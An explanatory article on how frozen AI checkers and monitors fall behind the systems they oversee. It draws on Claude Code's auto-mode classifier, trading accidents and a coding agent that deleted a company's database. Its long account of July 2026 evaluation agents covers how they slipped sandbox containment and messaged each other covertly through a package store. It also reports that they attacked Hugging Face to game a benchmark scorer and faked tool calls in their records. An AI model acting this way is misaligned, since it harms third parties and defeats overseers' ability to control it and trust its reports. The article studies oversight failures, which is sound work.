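# How frozen AI checkers fall behind adaptive systems: speed, scale and distribution shift

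## What a frozen checker is and how it can fall behind

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Suppose its developer retrains it every few weeks, while a second, unchanging model approves or blocks each command before it runs. The second model is a checker, a model or automated rule that judges another system's actions or outputs, and the coding agent is the overseen system. A checker is frozen if its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), rules and thresholds stay the same between releases, whatever happens in use.

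Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, contains such a pair. Anthropic's documentation describes an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions, so the user doesn't have to answer a prompt for each one. When auto mode launched in March 2026, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if the user's session ran on a different model, according to documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). A user could therefore run a newer agent under an older checker. By November 2026 the default checker was Claude Sonnet 5.

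Checkers go by several names. A classifier sorts cases into categories such as "allow" and "block". A monitor watches a stream of activity and raises alerts. A judge scores outputs, often to train the system that produced them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states instead of its text.

How frozen a checker is depends on its update interval, the time between one version and the next. A rule left unchanged for ten years and a model replaced every week are both frozen, but the weekly model has only seven days to fall behind. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US regulator of medical devices, describes the same range, from "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input and do not change with use, to algorithms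 that learn continuously. The paper also splits adaptation into learning from new data and putting the new version into service. A developer may therefore collect new cases every day for a checker that changes twice a year.

Parts of the same checker can be updated at different intervals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed prompt template with three slots, where customers list what they trust, what to block and what to exempt. Customers can edit the slots at any time, but the template changes only when Anthropic releases a new version. Since version 2.1.302, customers can also choose the classifier's model, and a customer who pins an old model makes the interval between updates even longer.

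A frozen checker can still respond to circumstances. For example, if a user writes "don't push", the auto mode classifier blocks later attempts to send code to the shared repository. The classifier itself hasn't changed, but it rereads the conversation, including that instruction, at every check. If the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message, the classifier may stop blocking those attempts.

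### Why developers freeze checkers

The plainest reason to freeze a checker is that its operator can test it once and rely on the result for as long as the test conditions resemble those of use. After any change, the checker has to be tested again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. It took a second round of tests to establish this, and a checker that changed every hour would need a new round every hour. The FDA had the same difficulty with medical software. Up to 2019, it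 had typically cleared only locked algorithms, and a change beyond the original authorization was likely to need a new review.

Freezing also helps make verdicts reproducible, so an engineer can replay a disputed decision and a developer can compare two versions of an agent on the same scale. Frozen weights are not quite enough when the checker is a language model, because these models commonly choose their words partly at random and may answer the same input differently each time. Willison distrusts AI-based defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) because they are non-deterministic. He prefers a sandbox, which restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules.

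Freezing a checker also prevents the system it oversees from retraining it. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested what happens without this protection. They trained an image generator on rewards from its own image-understanding component, which acted as the judge. They measured how well the judge ranked good examples above bad ones on a fixed set, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The frozen judge's score stayed at 0.812. When the judge shared trainable weights with the generator, the same kind of training lowered this score to 0.630.

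The same experiment showed the limit of this insulation. As the generator moved away from its starting point, the frozen judge's agreement with a panel of outside scorers on the new images fell from 0.76 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Its performance on the old examples had not changed. A persuasive justification could also still sway a frozen checker, so Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from what its classifier reads.

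### Late, swamped or out of date

The first example is a checker that reads the coding agent's log after each session. The agent misreads a request to tidy up, deletes branches of the shared code and copies an access token to an outside server. The checker correctly flags both actions twenty minutes later. Colleagues may be able to restore the branches from their own copies, but nobody can take back the token. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes milder versions of both actions. In one incident, an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, and in another, an agent uploaded an engineer's token to an internal computing cluster. The damage depends on how much the overseen system can do before anyone responds. Auto mode holds each action it reviews until the classifier has returned a decision, so users have to wait.

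Even a checker that responds quickly can face more activity than it can usefully examine. Coverage is the share of the overseen system's activity that the checker examines. With several hundred copies of an agent at work overnight, examining every action in full takes a lot of computing, so the operator can skip some actions or look at all of them more briefly. Auto mode does some of each. File reads and most edits inside the project bypass the classifier. In the design that Anthropic described, other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter, and only those it flags get a slower examination with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower examination cut that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so a single case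 changes it by nearly two percentage points. The people who review flags also have limited attention, and too many mistaken flags leave them less of it for the real ones.

The remaining way a checker can fail is by meeting a situation that it does not represent. Every checker has a world model, an explicit or learned representation of how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a checker's rules were written for agents that work on local files, but a retrained agent now runs on a rented cloud server and requests the machine's own credentials from the server's metadata service. The rules may treat this as an ordinary web request, since nothing in them connects the address with the credentials it returns. Anthropic added a default block for such requests in version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, and another in version 2.1.261 for public sharing-service links whose web address itself contains the shared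 content.

A checker that lacks information can still avoid a miss if its designers foresaw the gap. For example, when the agent issues a forced deletion whose target is a variable that the classifier cannot resolve, auto mode blocks the command until the exact path appears. Cases are harder when the checker has no sign that anything is missing. Staleness is the resulting loss of accuracy as the overseen system or the world changes around a frozen checker.

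### Two clocks

These failures depend on the review delay and the update interval. The review delay is the time between an action and a response that could stop or undo it. An alert does not end the delay if nobody acts on it. The update interval is the time between one version of the checker and the next.

Shortening a checker's review delay doesn't make its model more current, or vice versa. Auto mode's review delay is one exchange with a server before the action runs, but the model that gives the verdict may be months old, and faster hardware wouldn't update it. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. Even if OpenAI updated that monitor every night, it couldn't stop an action in a session that had already ended.

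How often a checker must be updated depends on how fast the cases change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safety training. The detector was trained on one month of labelled data, and its quality declined over the next nine months. The study found the drift slow enough for the detector to keep up through regular retraining on its own labels, with weekly, monthly and bi-monthly schedules among the options. This finding covers one stream of prompts, and an overseen system can change overnight, with no gradual drift beforehand, when its developer releases a new version.

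A checker can fall behind a system that is no more intelligent than it is. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines may outperform people at tasks without being more intelligent, because they act so much faster. People remain free to criticise the machine, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." The same applies to automated checkers. A checker that is an exact copy of the coding agent's model has the same ability as the agent, but it will still be late if it reads the logs the next morning, and unable to keep up if it must review five hundred agents alone. It may also become out of date once the developer retrains the agents but not the checker.

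Human reviewers can run out of capacity even when their ability stays the same. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers were not working on their own code, so 13.6% is a weak guide to what a careful engineer would catch. The change over a session is more informative. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length, and this consistency is a strength of fixed checkers.

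A checker can also be out of date without lacking ability. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a language model often degraded the probes that read its internal states, but that retraining the same simple kind of probe on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance.

Some errors are unrelated to being outpaced. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A faster or newer checker of the same kind could make the same mistake as soon as it was deployed.

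### Counting a checker's errors

Two rates describe how often a checker is wrong. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 actions by a coding agent, 100 of them bad.

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of bad cases that the checker passes, which in this table is 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Many papers call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. The share of flags that are mistaken is a different measure from the false-alarm rate, and here it is 45 of 125, or 36%.

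Most checkers produce a score and flag whatever reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the checker scores a random bad case higher than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two bad cases score 9 and 6 and three acceptable cases score 7, 3 and 1, there are six ways to pair a bad case with an acceptable one. The bad case scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

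An operator who looks only at a checker's AUROC can miss that its threshold no longer works. With the threshold at 5 points, the checker in this example flags both bad actions and one of the three acceptable ones. Suppose an update to the overseen system raises every score by 3 points. The order of the scores is the same, so the AUROC is still 5/6, but the checker now flags two of the three acceptable actions, which doubles the false-alarm rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this effect in real models. Across 18 comparisons before and after an update, no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst comparison the false-alarm rate at the frozen threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

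Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a checker was built on and the cases it meets in use. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states the assumption that such a shift breaks, which is that future inputs will resemble those the developers used to calibrate the classifier. New styles of jailbreak and commands for a new cloud service are changes in the inputs. An operator may notice these changes without knowing which cases are bad, because the inputs or the checker's scores start to look different.

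What counts as bad can also change while the inputs stay the same. Under the default rules that Willison copied out in March 2026, the auto mode classifier blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch because they bypass review by colleagues. Later versions allowed routine pushes of this kind, and Anthropic says that from version 2.1.211 the permission extended beyond the main branch and the agent's own working branches. A copy of the March checker would now raise a false alarm on a routine push to main. No statistic computed from the commands alone would reveal the error, so someone has to update the checker when the rules change.

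## Automated trading: errors faster than human response

Late responses to errors are easiest to study in automated trading, because exchanges record the time of every order and regulators have published detailed reconstructions of the worst accidents. The programs in these accidents were also simple, unable to learn and no more intelligent than the people who supervised them, so the effect of speed is easy to see.

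### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

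The fault lay in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. Knight was preparing SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once a parent order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

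From 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages. One technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, orders for pre-market trading led an internal system at Knight to start emailing a group of staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, so the firm had 89 minutes to find the fault before it caused any losses. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

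Once the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and in 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

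Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening, so most of the review delay came after detection. Their monitoring tool displayed positions only after execution, lagged when volume was high, sent no automatic alerts and did not show each account's limits. The unwanted positions went into an account that also held several other kinds of positions, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

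### The arithmetic of delay

If a system acts at a steady rate, the number of actions it completes before a response is the rate multiplied by the review delay:

actions completed = action rate × review delay

Knight's 4 million executions in 45 minutes average about 89,000 a minute, or nearly 1,500 a second. At that rate, stopping SMARS after five seconds would still have allowed about 7,400 executions, and stopping it after four and a half minutes, a tenth of the actual time, would have allowed 400,000. The real rate varied over the morning, so these figures are only rough estimates.

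The review delay can also grow by itself if the checker lacks capacity. While actions arrive faster than the checker can examine them, the backlog grows without limit:

backlog = (arrival rate − checking capacity) × time

Suppose 300 copies of a coding agent each take 40 actions an hour that need review. That makes 12,000 actions an hour, but the checker can examine only 9,000, so the backlog grows by 3,000 every hour. After an eight-hour night, 24,000 actions are waiting, and the checker needs another two hours and 40 minutes to reach the newest one. By then, the agent that took that action has taken about 107 more. If the checker can examine actions faster than they arrive, a burst can still cause a queue, but the checker eventually clears it.

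The operator in this example can buy a third more capacity, cut coverage to 75%, or make every agent wait for a verdict before it continues. With the existing capacity, waiting slows each agent by a quarter, from 40 actions an hour to 30, but no unreviewed action takes effect.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's accident, a fixed rule took seconds to halt trading in the E-Mini, a futures contract at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. on an already volatile day. The fund's program was set to make up 9% of the volume traded in the previous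 minute, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, while the same fund had needed more than five hours to sell that many in an earlier sale.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, first bought many of the contracts, then began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program had already reacted to rising volume by selling faster. Standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds.

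At 2:45:28 a CME rule called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says the rule is meant to stop a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Traders could still submit new orders during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

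The CFTC and SEC staffs credited the pause with easing some of the selling pressure and allowing buyers' interest to increase. They also cited it as evidence that a halt can give people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. They did not credit it with the whole recovery, and we can't tell from a single afternoon what would have happened without it. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the pause did not work by removing the original seller. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange and had an interest in the verdict, made the stronger claim that the pause ultimately led to the rally that restored equilibrium in the stock market that day. According to FIA, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of standing orders stayed much lower than before.

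The pause did not protect individual shares. At about 2:45 many trading firms' own systems stopped automatically because prices had crossed preset limits. Some firms switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could follow only some of the securities. Each halt was a reasonable precaution for the firm, but together the halts left some shares with almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a penny or less and others as high as $100,000. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, CME now uses a similar mechanism in which a pause in a futures contract also pauses the related options until a few seconds after the futures resume.

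The older rules for halting the whole stock market were not triggered on 6 May. A 10% fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading only if it came before 2:30 p.m., so even a fall that large at 2:45 would not have triggered a halt. The halts lasted up to two hours, partly because the New York Stock Exchange needed time to reopen trading in 1987, when regulators set the lengths. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) called these halts unnecessarily long for electronic markets and proposed that regulators consider an initial halt as short as ten minutes, available until 3:30 p.m. The old rules could act quickly enough, but their settings had been chosen when the market was slower. By 2020 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 was enough to trigger a halt, and Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) counted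 four such halts that year by 23 March.

### Checking before or after execution

Stop Logic kept up with trading programs because it was simple enough to run at their speed, checked every trade before it went through and could halt trading. A frozen rule that meets these conditions can keep up with the system it oversees, however fast that system is, because the system has to wait for the rule's check.

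Two of Knight's controls failed to stop the orders. SMARS had a price cap, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the day's first auction, including the 212 that led to the loss. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. Those positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. An automatic halt at $2 million would have triggered in about a second at that rate, or within ten seconds at a tenth of it. A limit on the total works whatever the cause of the error, so it would have worked even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. This makes enforcing such a limit a good task for a frozen checker.

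The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have checks of this kind, which block orders once a firm exceeds preset financial thresholds. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

A check before execution delays every action, including the harmless ones. For example, two-second checks on 400 coding-agent actions add about 13 minutes. Mistaken blocks add further delay. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the checker would stop one or two acceptable actions out of the 400. The checker must also decide without seeing the result, and the pressure to answer quickly limits how much it can examine.

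Checking after execution doesn't delay the work, and the checker can take longer, look at the outcome and compare many actions with one another. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works this way, reading interactions after they end. The drawback is that the system can keep acting until the review is done, and any harmful actions then have to be undone, where that is possible. After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled the 20,000 extreme trades. Reversing them had side effects, because traders who cannot predict which trades will stand may become less willing to trade. Many firms complained that they could not see how the 60% cut-off was chosen.

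After the crash, regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, all markets stopped trading it for at least five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee objected that the pause blocked trading even when willing buyers had returned, and that single erroneous trades had sometimes set it off. The rule also reacted only after a trade was completed, so it could not prevent the trade that triggered it. The committee recommended adding a price band, so that markets would reject trades outside the band and let others continue, with a full pause only if the market did not recover within a short time.

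### A database deleted in nine seconds

Even a fast human response can do little against a single destructive action, as an accident on 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry) shows. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account that the company's founder, Jer Crane, gave soon afterwards. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it came across credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and the agent deleted it with one request in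 nine seconds.

No check before execution stopped the agent on the route it took. Railway's programming interface (API) carried out any request with a valid token, without requiring confirmation. PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unasked, but a model can fail to follow instructions, and nothing enforced these. Cursor's documentation also described guardrails that could stop destructive commands, but Crane reported that Cursor's safeguards failed.

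In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website could undo the deletion for 48 hours. He confirmed that the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers, but Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed and that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone, and his company went back to a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, Railway later recovered all the data.

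Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. A response that fast would limit the damage from many errors, but here the agent needed only one action, so how fast it acted hardly mattered. A review had to come while the action was still reversible. Railway has since extended its 48-hour window for undoing deletions to those made through the API, so a customer who notices after ten minutes can now undo one. The agent still doesn't have to wait for a review, but the data stays in storage for two more days even when the customer wants it gone. The window covers only deletions, and a command that overwrote the records inside a live database would still take effect immediately.

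## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: alerts that came late or were not acted on

OpenAI's staff saw AI agents evading their restrictions in late May 2026, more than six weeks before agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Further alerts in June and early July also reached people who could have stopped the agents. OpenAI had far longer to respond than the founder of PocketOS, who had no time, or Knight Capital's staff, who had 45 minutes to stop a faulty program.

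The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it also switched off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a shared package store that OpenAI hosted internally, and they used it to send one another messages and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents went on to run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, take credentials and some internal data, and download four private code repositories.

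Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve honestly. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

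### Warnings from May to July

On 12 May an agent posted the first message on the board, asking for a file that was missing from its task. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw disallowed internet access, but the board stayed in use.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for open connections on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before the alert, and they used those rights until 4 July, when the volume of their activity crashed the service.

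The crash led to the alert of 5 July. This time responders found the administrator-level compromise, took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. A rebuilt version went online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times UTC), and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations the next day. At 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. Responders had described the message board in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it or how much communication between agents mattered.

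Hugging Face's systems first leaked internal data to the agents at 04:38 on 11 July, and agents ran their first commands there at 16:07. Hugging Face noticed the attack through a system that uses language models to sort security signals, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. In its public notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

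OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 on 19 July, about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took over part of the evaluation's own infrastructure. One agent solved its benchmark task three minutes before the shutdown began. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

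| Date | Warning | Response | Time from the first leak at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Internal team sees message board and disallowed internet access | Board stays in use | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | On-call staff let the run continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Alert after Artifactory crashes | Staff rebuild Artifactory; evaluations resume on 7 July | 5 days 9 hours before |
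| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping runs after 5 hours 34 minutes | 8 days 7 hours after |
| 20 July | Matching credentials | OpenAI links the two incidents and blocks ExploitGym | 9 days after |

The 19 July alert came nearly six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face ended it without help from any of OpenAI's controls.

### What a faster response would have changed

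Hugging Face published its own timeline on 27 July. The company recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, the first at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That is an average of about 163 an hour over nearly 108 hours. At that average rate, a response 30 minutes after the first action would have come after about 80 actions, less than half a percent of the total.

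A response after a week would have been too late to stop any of the agents' actions. At the average rate, the formula gives about 27,000 actions in a week, which is more than the agents carried out because Hugging Face had cut them off by then.

The actions were not evenly spread, so the average rate understates activity in the busiest periods. According to a passage of the timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. Even if all 17,600 actions had fallen within that time, a steady rate would have been only about 150 per half hour.

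However, the number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. By 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first leak, live Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board. A response 30 minutes after the leak would have come four minutes too late to keep other agents from seeing them, but Hugging Face could still have revoked the credentials, and nobody had yet run a command on its servers. A response 30 minutes after the agents first reached the internet on 8 July would have come three days before the leak.

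### One plan in many records

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. The investigators sampled 30 agents' records at random and found that nine contained work that came from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

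The steps of the attack were therefore spread across different records. One agent found working credentials and posted them, others got Hugging Face's servers to release data, and another wrote the tool that let agents keep sending commands to those servers. On the evening of 11 July, an agent in a separate evaluation read four files of results that other agents had copied from the servers into a public dataset. It never accessed the servers. A checker that read only this agent's record would have seen it open public files, but would have needed the other records to trace those files to Hugging Face's servers.

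Some agents also sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others, for example by trying to take down their own target program to see what would replace it. Viewed alone, the record of such an experiment could look like a run that had crashed. Related actions could also be days apart. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights.

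A checker could look for such connections by comparing records, but 1,200 records make about 719,000 pairs. Watching the services that the agents share takes less work. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory passed through one area of the service. Agents consistently began their messages there with the same two letters. A fixed rule that measured unusual activity in that area might have revealed the board without reading any agent's reasoning. It would have missed messages on outside services, which some agents also used.

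Reading the transcripts afterwards was slow and expensive. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Over six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits on AI agents to read them. The agents made mistakes, and one left a large amount of data out of a chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

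The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained tool calls an agent had faked, so the record showed one command while another ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the same transcripts showed the preparations for them. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true if an agent tampered with a tool and the logs correctly stored what the tool then returned, in which case a checker reading those logs would still have seen false results.

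A checker that read one record at a time would still have caught a lot. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and often said explicitly that they wanted to deceive the scorer. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from Codex, its coding product, on a set of these records, and in these preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Such a checker would probably have missed the size and purpose of the plan, but it could have given staff a reason to stop the run and look further.

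### How much of the failure came from a frozen checker

The containment rules best fit the description of a frozen checker. They were fixed, reflected what OpenAI calls its understanding of the threat at the time, and treated a shared package store as a safe alternative to the internet. Meanwhile, the main model in the attack was being trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

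OpenAI updated these controls on 5 and 6 July, but the update closed the routes the agents had already used, and agents found another within two days. More frequent updates would have helped only if each one had also blocked methods the agents had not yet tried.

OpenAI already had models monitoring the reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended this monitoring to research workloads. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged in October that no monitor for misaligned behaviour was active on the evaluations where the incident began. The age of these monitors therefore made no difference. The tests with the Codex reviewer support the same conclusion, because OpenAI was already using that checker in its products but had not applied it to these runs.

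OpenAI also had limited capacity to examine the runs. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, describes evaluations that ran on a separate system without default monitoring and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

An outdated checker also can't explain the response on 27 June. The security tool raised a correct alert and responders found the cause, but the run continued, so retraining the tool would have changed nothing. The responders may have been influenced by an outdated assumption, since a port sweep can look like normal behaviour in a test that asks agents to attack software. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Most of the delay before the intrusion came from missing coverage and decisions about alerts. The containment rules were the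 fixed control that fell behind a changing system.

Hugging Face's own investigation provides a clearer example of a fixed checker in an unfamiliar situation. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety systems blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days this would usually have taken.

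### OpenAI's claim about its later monitoring

In August OpenAI claimed that the monitoring it had deployed by then would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In October it described a test that replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors on. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach.

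The monitors would plausibly have detected something, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the claim comes from the company whose controls failed, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has been published. Wijk and colleagues could not provide any because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI also built the expanded system after studying this incident, so the replay does not test whether the system would catch an unfamiliar attack. Nor can replaying one attack show how many false alarms the same monitors raise on ordinary runs.

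The timing is also ambiguous, because it is unclear which event counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the first leak at Hugging Face. If the alert in the replay came half an hour after that, "more than 30 hours" is a considerable understatement. If the escape was a later event, on the night of 9 July, the alert would have come after agents had run code in a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, quoted by The Tribune, that staff could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services."

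The replay also leaves out the human response. Staff received a correct alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so an earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the agents.

### The 30-minute rule

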